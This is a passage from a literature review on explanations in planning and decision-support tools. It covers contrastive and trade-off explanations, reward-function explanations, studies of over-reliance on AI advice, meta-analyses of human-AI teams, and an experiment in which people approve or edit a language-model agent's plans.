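Krarup, Coles and colleagues recommend that automatic explanations account for the whole difference between the plans, leave the original plan's cost unchanged, and be minimal. Support for minimal explanations is mixed, since only 71 of the 151 matched explanations relied on a single abstraction. People were also often wrong, and in 48 cases they mentioned a fact that had no effect on the difference. For example, many thought that a satellite took longer because it had to switch on a second instrument, although it could do this while doing other things. Software should therefore give the same kind of reasons as people do, but more accurately.

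For someone refining objectives, a cause has a practical advantage over a cost difference. A user who knows only that the unrefrigerated truck takes ten minutes longer can accept or reject it, but one who knows that the meat would spoil can also look for a cool box or deliver the meat separately. Explanations of why goals clash have the same advantage over a bare list of conflicts. But participants in this study only wrote explanations and didn't use them to choose a plan or change a goal, so the study shows what explanations people produce, not which ones help them.

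### Trying alternatives without an explanation

Whether a user asks why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 or instructs the planner to make him load it, the planner solves the task with that constraint added and the user sees the result. This kind of contrastive explanation is a "what if" experiment with a comparison added, so a tool that lets people change a plan and plan again may already provide most of the explanation's benefit.

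The evidence doesn't establish how much the comparison adds. The warehouse study tested this most directly, because both groups could try alternatives and only one had the differences highlighted, but it measured only satisfaction. In the home-energy study, people without explanations couldn't try alternatives, so the other group's higher ratings may come from the chance to experiment. A third group that could request new schedules without the side-by-side comparison or the message about the bill would have separated the effect of experimenting from the effect of the explanation.

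*Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2023) examined interaction more directly. It used two controlled studies to investigate whether feedback and interaction help people calibrate their trust in optimisation software, so that they rely on a good solution and doubt a poor one. Calibrated trust would help the parent decide whether the planner had found the best afternoon for the goals she entered, but she could judge that correctly and still have entered the wrong goals.

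The 2022 results for Parent's Afternoon suggest that trying alternatives is sometimes not enough to work out which goals fit together. The fire chief's request shows how it can also be inefficient. The planner finds no plan if he asks for all four actions, or if he gives up any one of them, because one of the two conflicts always remains. If he wants to give up as little as possible, he will fail five times before he tries giving up two. A list of the two conflicts would save him those attempts.

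Experiments have a different advantage in that they can show the user a complete plan, which may reveal something she cares about but never listed as a goal, such as the children's long wait in the car. A conflict can only involve listed goals. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this advantage comes from simulated travellers. To observe this effect in people, a study would need participants with their own preferences and a tool that let them add a goal after seeing a plan.

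## Explaining how a system weighs its objectives

The parent either cooks dinner or gives it up. Other objectives, such as arriving early or avoiding accidents, can be met to different degrees, so a planner has to know how much of one is worth giving up for another. A common method is to give each objective a weight and minimise the weighted sum. The weights act as priorities, which may differ from the user's. An explanation can show the user what the planner gave up and what it gained, so she can object if she would have chosen differently.

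### A robot with three objectives

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed explanations of how a planner weighs its objectives and tested them on a simulated delivery robot. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. It may hit obstacles at full speed, so the planner uses the expected number of collisions per trip. An expected 0.4 collisions means four in every ten trips, on average.

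The cost of taking action a in situation s is

C(s,a) = Σᵢ kᵢ · QAᵢ(s,a)

Each QAᵢ (for "quality attribute") measures one objective, and kᵢ is its weight. The planner adds up the weighted values over the whole journey and picks the plan with the lowest expected total. Time has a standard unit and collisions can be counted, but intrusiveness has no natural measure, so the designers assign it penalties. A total of these penalties would mean little to a user, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

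Suppose the planner's weights are 1 per minute, 20 per collision and 3 for each place where the robot is somewhat intrusive, while the user's weights are 1, 5 and 1.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Somewhat intrusive places | Cost to the planner | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 15 | 0.4 | 0 | 23 | 17 |
| Direct | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 32 | 16 |

The planner chooses the long route, although the user would be slightly better off with the direct one. To explain the choice, the software takes each objective in turn and looks for a plan that improves it. For travel time, it first sets a target below the current 15 minutes. It then makes the weight on time very small, keeps the other weights, and looks for the plan that scores best under these weights while meeting the target. The result should be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan improves one objective without making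 another worse.

Finally, the software fills in a template. In this example, the robot would tell the user that the direct route is five minutes faster but would add 0.4 expected collisions and make the robot somewhat intrusive in two places. It would say that it rejected this route because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion. No route can improve on zero intrusive places, so for that objective the software would report that the current value is the best possible.

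If the target is too close to the current value, the alternative may be only a few seconds faster and reveal little about the planner's priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask for a larger improvement, but they accept an alternative that falls short of it, with a penalty, as long as it still improves on the current plan. The designer chooses the size of the improvement and the penalty.

This method, unlike those that add the user's suggestion as a constraint, doesn't require her to think of an alternative. But the software searches with the planner's weights, so it may miss the alternative she would like best. For example, a third route, past the offices, might also take ten minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions and six somewhat intrusive places. Under the planner's weights, its penalty excluding time is 26, compared with 22 for the direct route, so the software shows only the direct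 route.

A different user might weigh time and collisions as the planner does but give each intrusive place a weight of only 0.5. For her, the long route would score 23, the direct route 27 and the office route 21, where lower is better. If no route has fewer than 0.4 expected collisions, another route can improve on the long one only in time, and the direct route is the only alternative she sees. Because the direct route is worse for her than the long route, she would wrongly conclude that the planner had chosen the best route.

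### Can people tell when the robot's priorities differ from theirs?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant received a cost profile, a list of prices such as $1 per second of travel time, to use in place of their own preferences. All had passed a test on applying such a profile.

Participants then saw three building maps, each with the robot's proposed route and its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. They judged whether each route was the best available for their profile and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. In half of the study's 48 scenarios, the planner had used the weights in the participant's profile, and in the other half it had used randomly chosen weights that led to a worse route for that profile.

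The researchers randomly chose which participants also received explanations, each with one to three alternative routes. In both groups, they checked whether people had correctly calculated the cost of the robot's route and could answer an easy extra question. They removed seven people who failed at least one check, leaving 50 with explanations and 49 without.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The paper's discussion words this result as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that is a different claim, and it can't be true if people without explanations are right more than about a quarter of the time. Converting the regression results into probabilities for a typical participant and scenario gives these estimates:

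| Correct answers | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's route was the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better route existed | 44% | 75% |

People without explanations accepted the robot's route 68 per cent of the time when it was the best and 56 per cent when it wasn't, so their answers depended very little on whether the robot shared their priorities. With explanations, the figures were 89 and 25 per cent. These estimates are based on the assumption that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer equally in both kinds of scenario, and the researchers found no significant evidence against it.

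Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.74), or 0.43 standard deviations. Without explanations, average confidence was about 2.8 whether or not the route was the best, so people didn't notice they were doing worse when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to 4, counting confidence as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points (1.03 to 2.42), or 0.62 standard deviations.

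This is strong evidence that the explanations helped people with this task, but much of the benefit may have come from seeing the alternatives. People without explanations had to find a better route on the map and estimate its collisions and intrusiveness themselves, while those with explanations could work out the price of each alternative with a calculator. No group saw the alternatives without the statement about what the robot considered worthwhile, so the study can't show whether that statement added anything.

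### From noticing a mismatch to correcting it

Participants only had to say whether the route was the best. A user refining her objectives would also have to work out what to change, and the explanation gives her limited help with that.

In the example with two routes, the planner rejects the direct route because

5 × k(time) < 0.4 × k(collisions) + 2 × k(intrusion)

With the planner's weights, this is 5 < 8 + 6. The user disagrees because with her weights the right-hand side is only 2 + 2. She learns from the explanation that the extra collisions and intrusion together outweigh the five minutes under the planner's weights, but not how much each contributes.

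She might guess that the planner is too cautious about collisions and lower the collision weight from 20 to 5. The right-hand side is then 2 + 6, and the robot still takes the long route. Even a weight of zero would leave 6, which is more than 5. Lowering only the intrusion weight doesn't work either, because collisions alone contribute 8. She has to lower both, and she could easily give up before discovering this. If the explanation also listed the weights or each objective's share of the cost, she could see the problem immediately.

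The user may also revise her own priorities, for instance on learning that saving five minutes doubles the expected collisions. In the experiment, this would have counted as an error, because the cost profile was fixed. Sukkerd and colleagues expect people's preferences to change over time and between situations, which is one reason they think mismatches are inevitable. The study shows that explanations help people detect a mismatch, and so recognise that either the planner's weights or their own priorities need another look.

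### Setting targets instead of weights

Adjusting weights is awkward even for someone who knows which ones to change. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) points out that weights have no clear meaning to the person setting them. In the robot example, a weight of 20 per collision makes sense only if time is measured in minutes and has a weight of 1. If the software measured time in seconds and kept its weight at 1, the same priorities would require a collision weight of 1,200.

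A weighted sum can also exclude some reasonable plans. Suppose route A disturbs ten offices, route B disturbs none but takes ten minutes longer than A, and route C disturbs six and takes six minutes longer than A. With equal weights, A and B each score 10 and C scores 12, where lower is better. With any other weights, either A or B still scores lower than C. No route beats C on both objectives, but a user who wants this compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights.

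She could instead set a target for each objective. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model chat interface for such problems, traces this approach to Wierzbicki's work in 1982. The idea is that people can often state the levels they want more naturally than exact weights. The user supplies a list of targets, called a reference point, and the software returns a Pareto-optimal solution that is near it or better. She then accepts the solution or changes her targets and tries again.

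In the simplest version, the software minimises the largest shortfall. If the user allows six extra minutes and six disturbed offices, route A disturbs four offices too many, route B takes four minutes too long, and route C meets both targets, so the software picks C.

This is a form of iterative planning, with targets in place of enforced goals. A user who sets ambitious targets may get a disappointing result without knowing which target caused it. Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, address this problem with R-XIMO, a method they first published in 2022. R-XIMO estimates how each target affected each part of the solution and suggests which target to relax.

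R-XIMO uses SHAP values, a technique based on game theory for explaining machine-learning models. Suppose a forest owner sets targets for timber income and stored carbon. With typical targets for both, the software's solution stores 50 units of carbon. Replacing only the typical income target with hers reduces this to 40, replacing only the carbon target increases it to 56, and replacing both gives 48.

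Her income target lowers carbon by ten units when introduced first and by eight when introduced second, an average effect of −9. Her carbon target raises it by six units when introduced first and by eight when introduced second, an average of +7. The two averages add up to −2, the change from 50 to 48. With many objectives, the software approximates these averages because trying every combination takes too long.

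If the owner now says that she wants more carbon, R-XIMO calls carbon the "target" objective. The objective whose requested value reduced carbon the most is its "rival", here income. The software suggests that she ask for less income in her next reference point to get more carbon. With only two objectives the rival is obvious, so the calculation becomes useful when there are several and she can't tell which of her other demands is keeping carbon down.

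Misitano and colleagues tested the suggestions statistically and found that following them improved the chosen objective most of the time on the problems they tried. The tests did not measure whether a person would be happier with the resulting solution.

They also tried R-XIMO with a decision-maker working on a Finnish forestry problem, who found the suggestions helpful but the more general explanations too wordy to be of much use. Because the decision-maker had expertise and could revise the targets, this case is closer to objective refinement than the experiment with fixed cost profiles. But it was a single case without a comparison. The decision-maker may also have valued the suggestions only because they gave a next step, which can be followed without understanding the trade-offs.

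A later method, developed by Corrente and colleagues (2024), represents preferences as "if–then" rules, which both guide the search and explain its results. Afsar, Lárraga and Miettinen (2025) examined whether LIME, another technique for explaining machine-learning models, could replace SHAP. In their 2025 presentation, Misitano and colleagues still listed as an open question how to measure the usefulness of explanations and suggestions in this field.

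### Explaining a reward function

Researchers who build learning agents often use the same kind of weighted sum, but maximise it and call it a reward function:

R(s) = ω₁φ₁(s) + ω₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature of the situation, such as the distance to an obstacle, and each ω is a weight. An agent can infer the weights from a person's demonstrations or feedback. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) argues that people can teach such an agent more efficiently if it explains what it has inferred so far.

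An agent can explain its reward function by listing the weights, showing examples of its behaviour, or breaking down the reward for an action into parts. It can also give an abstraction, which groups related features and leaves out detail. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares a broad range of these techniques for reward functions of different complexity.

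When reward functions had more features, participants understood them less well and found them more work. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but giving participants all or nearly all of that information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions led to better understanding than the remaining techniques. For complex rewards, they were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. The best technique therefore depends partly on how much attention the user can spare.

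In her thesis, Sanneman also varied the number of tasks people did at once and the number of agents involved. Together, the experiments again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the domain and the user. Participants rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, which may mean that several simple plans are easier to follow than one complicated plan.

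Combining explanations may also help people understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* divided 124 people among four versions of a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen the agent focused on, some saw bars that broke down its predicted rewards, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This doesn't establish that two explanations are better than one, which would require comparing the group that saw both directly with the groups that saw only one.

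### How researchers score understanding

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used two tests of whether people had understood a reward function. In the first, participants rank the function's features by importance. Their score is the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both their ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers B, A, C, the rankings share two comparisons (A above C and B above C) out of four, for a score of 0.5.

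In the second test, participants show the best behaviour they can find. The score is

1 − (R(best) − R(participant)) ÷ (R(best) − R(worst))

If the best path earns 3 points, the worst −2 and the participant's 2, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Someone can do well on this test without knowing the exact weights, because different weights may lead to the same path. The two tests correspond to what Sanneman calls feature alignment and policy alignment.

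To predict how an abstraction would affect understanding and workload, the researchers measured its complexity by how much information it keeps about the original features, and its distortion by how badly it predicts the reward. Suppose four squares on a map have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. If the explanation treats them all alike, its complexity is zero bits and the average squared error is 0.82. Grouping the two good squares and the two bad ones takes one bit and reduces the error to 0.01. Showing all four separately takes two bits and removes the remaining error.

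The grouping matters as much as the level of detail. Pairing the best square with the second-worst, and the second-best with the worst, also takes one bit, but the error is still 0.81. The researchers used the information bottleneck method to find groupings that predict the reward well for their complexity. For comparison, they made poor groupings, such as vertical strips that ignored where the rewards were.

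In their first experiment, 51 people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid. Each person worked with two reward functions, one that changed smoothly across the grid and one with random values. The researchers analysed the answers of 45 people and found these rank correlations:

| | Smooth grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.63 | −0.68 |
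| Complexity and workload | 0.23 | 0.53 |

All except the 0.23 were significant. In a second experiment, with rewards based on colours, distortion again predicted how well people ranked the features but not how well they chose a path. The researchers suspect the more complicated display was the reason.

The strong correlations with understanding are less surprising given that the researchers deliberately included maps that contained little information about the reward. People who saw those maps could hardly have ranked the features correctly. The result supports using distortion to screen out bad explanations before anyone sees them. It doesn't show whether people who understand a reward function can improve it, because participants couldn't change the rewards.

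### Correcting the reward

*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) describes the full cycle in which an agent learns a reward function from a person and explains it, and the person notices where it is wrong and provides new demonstrations to correct it. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour with their rewards. For example, a car might earn 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, which suggests that the reward function discourages swerving. Wehner tested the explanations on a machine-learning model that stood in for a person, so the results don't show whether people would notice the errors or correct them.

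Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, did measure people's corrections. In their study, a person demonstrates how to carry a cup by guiding the robot's arm. If the cup always stays upright but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or paid it little attention. The software looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them, tells the person which one it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations.

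Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions, in varying order. The robot either asked for demonstrations without further information, showed the movement it had learned before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The software then learned a new reward function, and the researchers scored the movements it favoured by the true reward, scaled to the range of possible rewards.

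The average score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no information and by 0.016 when it showed its movement. Naming the feature led to significantly better results than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the rise was only about two per cent of the possible range.

The difference between conditions may come from how the software interpreted the new demonstrations rather than from their quality. After naming the laptop, the software treated them as evidence mainly about the laptop and only weakly about the other features. In the other two conditions it treated them as equally strong evidence about every feature, because it had no information about what the person had concentrated on. When the researchers applied the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.18). Without it, the score in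 the explanation condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two.

Naming a feature therefore helped mainly by guiding how the software interpreted what people did next. This is an advantage because that interpretation is justified only if the person knows which feature to focus on. With twelve participants, the study can't establish whether the explanation also made the demonstrations more informative. It seems to have changed them, since participants mostly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and the other features varied more. After watching the robot's movement, participants often misidentified the problem.

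These reports are a rough check of whether people understood what the robot had failed to learn, so Merker and colleagues have some evidence on understanding as well as corrections. Their study did not use tests like those of Sanneman and colleagues, and it can't show whether the people who understood the gap best also made the best corrections. The explanation always named the right feature, which the software might not do in practice.

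Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot's movement, and two preferred no information. Average workload was slightly lower with explanations (25.6, against 28.1 and 28.3 in the other two conditions), but the difference was not significant. Some people found it easier to correct a movement they had seen than to act on a general statement about a feature.

Participants' corrections could improve the robot's objectives, but participants had no reason to reconsider their own. The researchers told them what to care about (an upright cup, a low path, and distance from the laptop and from people) and reminded them before each condition. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. Someone who had never thought about the laptop would then have to decide whether she cared about it.

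## Explanations in decision support: correcting a system or trusting it too much

Most experiments on explanations study a simpler situation than iterative planning. A system recommends one answer, for instance that a hotel review is fake, and a person accepts or rejects it. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can count cases of over-reliance, where a person accepts a system's output even though it is wrong or does not serve the person's aims.

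The parent could rely too much on a planner in the same way. If nobody has specified that the children are too young to wait alone, the planner may return a plan that leaves them at the sports ground for an hour. An explanation that no other order of errands leaves time for shopping could make her more willing to accept this plan, even though the planner lacks the most important fact.

### How explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

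*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which people received advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

Explanations can change how people respond to advice without making them more accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Without explanations, a user accepts 90 per cent of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice. She gets 72 cases right by accepting the advice and 10 by overruling it, 82 in total. With explanations, she accepts 95 per cent of the correct advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice. She now gets 76 cases right by accepting and 6 by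 overruling, which is again 82.

If the system were right about 95 cases, the same change in her behaviour would raise her score from 88 to about 92, because there would be little wrong advice to accept. This may be why earlier studies, as Bansal and colleagues note, found a benefit from explanations only where the system alone did better than both the person and the team. With such a system, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves their score, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

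An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong answer. Someone who checks only whether the reasons sound sensible will accept that answer. People who spend longer on advice don't necessarily examine it more critically, either. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Explanations made people take longer to choose, and structured explanations that were always visible also made them accept more recommendations. Unstructured explanations slowed people the most but did not raise acceptance. The acceptance rates cover good and bad recommendations together, so some of the extra acceptance may have been justified.

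A recent fact-checking experiment measured separately how often people used correct and wrong AI predictions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged claims with the help of an AI prediction and two documents containing evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives further figures for the experiment. On average, participants used the prediction 73 per cent of the time when it was correct and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Across the three conditions, which differed in the explanations people saw, use ranged from 71 to 76 per cent for correct predictions and from 32 to 39 per cent for wrong ones.

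The differences are small, but they follow the pattern that Bansal and colleagues describe. People used both correct and wrong predictions most often in one condition, and used both least often in another.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make different measures comparable, it converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples.

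People with AI support did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give the effect of explanations less attention.

The evidence does not fully support that advice. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups also differ in their tasks, participants and systems. Explanations could therefore have a moderate effect even if the difference between the groups is not significant. The average also combines explanations that help people check advice with explanations that only make it sound convincing, and their effects may cancel out.

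Whether people or the system were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same set-up for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the system.

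The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the collection grows as new ones appear. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI support again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

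This time, people gained more from AI support when it came with explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they tested many features of the studies one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and features such as task type and the presence of explanations overlap. The agents may also have made screening mistakes. A second AI system agreed with 90 per cent of their decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 per cent on full papers, and the researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage.

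Even if explanations caused the larger gain, people may not have become better at judging the advice. The gain is measured against people working alone, and in decision tasks the AI did considerably better than they did. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, as in the example with 95 correct cases.

Both sets of averages are hard to apply to iterative planning. The 2024 analysis included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone. A planner can't choose between cooking and the match unless someone states what each is worth, and the parent can't easily work out which of 19 goals fit together. In studies with assigned utilities, researchers could have given the planner the points and let it find the best plan without participants. The planner would then have looked far superior, but only because the experimenters had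 already decided what each goal was worth, which is normally the user's job.

A more relevant finding from 2026 is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task (p = 0.005 compared with people alone, and p = 0.031 compared with whichever did better alone). Iterative planning divides the work this way, since the user chooses the goals and the planner works out how to achieve them. The finding is exploratory, like the one about explanations, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

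### When explanations make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. They can accept the AI's advice, do the task themselves, or check the advice, perhaps using an explanation. If using the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have no more reason to check the advice than they would without it.

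Suppose that a fifth of a system's advice is wrong and that each wrong decision costs the user £1. A check that always catches the error is worth 20 pence on average. If she would pay 30 pence to avoid the effort of checking, she does better to accept all the advice unchecked. An explanation that reduces this figure to 10 pence makes checking worthwhile. So does raising the loss to £2, because the original check is then worth 40 pence.

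The delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues fits this account. Working out the cost of the routes in an explanation took less effort than searching the map for a better one, and participants became better both at accepting the best route and at rejecting a worse one. Explanations therefore don't necessarily make people accept more bad advice along with the good.

The fact-checkers also wanted evidence they could check. Sixty-four per cent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened neither. They rated the evidence as more useful than anything else they saw, including the explanations. The explanations were still somewhat useful as summaries, and because participants could compare them with the documents, a mismatch could reveal a mistake. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

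An exact conflict reported by a planning tool follows from the task description, so the parent doesn't have to verify the software's search. She does need to know whether the description is right, and the conflict may help her find out. If the tool reports that shopping and the match exclude each other, she may remember the supermarket next to the pitch and realise that it is missing from the description. She wouldn't have noticed this if the tool had reported only that no plan exists.

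The conflict studies couldn't test this benefit. Their scenarios, which involved parents, trucks and rovers, were fictional, so the planner's description of them was correct by definition and participants had no reason to doubt it. Participants could lose points by misunderstanding the rules, but not by trusting the planner's description of them.

### Evidence for and against each option

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to stop recommending an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that decision aids should instead show people the evidence for and against each option, which he calls evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of a clinical system, contrasts evaluative AI with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the system gives an answer and explains why it is correct. Miller still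 sees a use for recommendations, for example where decisions have to be made at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that an observation e gives to a hypothesis h is

WoE(h, e) = log₂ [P(e if h is true) ÷ P(e if h is false)]

Suppose irregular borders occur in 60 per cent of cancerous moles and 15 per cent of harmless ones. An irregular border then has a weight of log₂(0.60 ÷ 0.15) = 2, which is evidence for cancer. A regular border has a weight of log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.85), or about −1.1, which is evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies this measure to images of skin lesions and shows users the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

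When Le and colleagues tested their approach, people who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who received recommendations or only explanations. However, they failed to use correct help slightly more often than people who received recommendations, a problem known as under-reliance.

A later test was less encouraging. For *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text. They had no AI support, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a way to explore other interpretations, or evidence without any recommendation. The researchers scored their judgements with two measures:

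d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of texts with the theme in which a person reports it, and F is the share of texts without the theme in which she reports it. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 98 per cent about 2. d′ measures how well she distinguishes the two kinds of text, and c measures how reluctant she is to say yes.

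Someone with H = 84 per cent and F = 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Someone with H = 98 per cent and F = 50 per cent also has a d′ of about 2, but her c is about −1. She can tell the texts apart equally well but says yes too readily. An AI system can therefore change people's decisions without making them more discerning. The title of the 2026 study summarises its outcome in these terms.

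The same distinction applies to objective refinement. Conflict explanations could make the parent more willing to give up goals in general, without helping her recognise which ones she would miss. If participants are scored on assigned points, an experimenter could measure the two effects separately by counting how often they drop goals they should keep and how often they keep goals they should drop.

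Goal-conflict explanations already resemble Miller's proposal, because the software shows what each goal excludes and leaves the choice to the user. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot recommends a route and gives reasons for it, but its explanations still helped people reject bad routes. Whether the system makes a recommendation may therefore matter less than whether users can see the alternatives and compare them by their own priorities.

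### Letting people correct the system

An explanation of exactly where a system went wrong may show the user what to change, but that helps her little if she can only accept or reject the answer. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza and colleagues developed an approach in which the system explains each prediction and the user explains her corrections back to it. For example, if a program files a message under the wrong topic because of one word, she can tell it to give that word less weight.

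One prototype learning system combined explanations with a new way of making corrections. Participants who used it understood the system 52 per cent better than people who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly. Because they had both features, the comparison can't show how much either contributed.

In two experiments, one with a poor model and one with a better one, Smith-Renner and colleagues separately varied whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback (*No Explainability without Accountability*, 2020). With the poor model, people found explanations frustrating if they had no way to respond. The results for the better model suggested that a system shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without providing explanations. People expected the model to improve whether or not they had given any feedback. These findings concern frustration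 and expectations, so they don't show that combining explanations with feedback led to better corrections.

The household-electricity study by Liu, McAreavey and Liu shows the same problem in a planning tool. Participants saw that the dryer ran before the washing machine but had no way to enter the missing rule. Merker and colleagues' robot accepted corrections, and the explanation helped mainly because the software used it to interpret them.

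Planning tools differ in what they let people correct. The goal-conflict tools explain which goals clash and let users select different ones, so a user who learns that cooking and the match clash can act on the answer immediately. The study versions don't let her correct the description of the task. If she remembered that there was a supermarket by the pitch, she couldn't add it, and she would be as stuck as the participants who wanted to move the dryer. An explanation can help people refine their objectives only if it concerns something they can change.

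### Approving or editing an agent's plan

Language-model agents have made it common for people to see a plan and change it. An agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching for flights or making a payment, and carries them out through other software. Many agents write a plan for the user to approve before acting. Unlike plans from the planners in earlier sections, these plans aren't guaranteed to achieve the goal.

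He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with such an agent. All participants saw the plan, but they were randomly assigned whether they could edit it (by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps) and whether they could control its execution (by approving or changing each action). The actions were simulated. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that was already old in 2025, and its plans were flawed in three of the six tasks.

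Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Among the 63 people who had no control over either the plan or its execution, the answers were:

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
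| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust had very little to do with the quality of the plan. Including those who could control only the execution, they trusted about 87 per cent of the flawed plans and about the same share of the correct ones. He et al. think the plans seemed plausible because their structure was clear and logical. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

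The researchers counted trust as well calibrated if people trusted a plan rated 5 and distrusted any other. This is questionable because they had asked people about the outcome. The agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite a flaw in the plan, so most people who trusted that plan were right about what would happen. The trip to Japan had the opposite problem, since the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Trust was still poorly calibrated when judged by results, because nearly everyone trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

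Editing plans did not help participants calibrate their trust. It raised the quality of one plan and lowered the quality of four. The plan for the currency request put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Some participants noticed this and split the step, so about 12 per cent of those who could edit got the correct result, while nobody else did. In the three tasks with correct plans, editing lowered average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, it also reduced the share of correct results, from 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that couldn't edit to 75 and 82 per cent in those that could.

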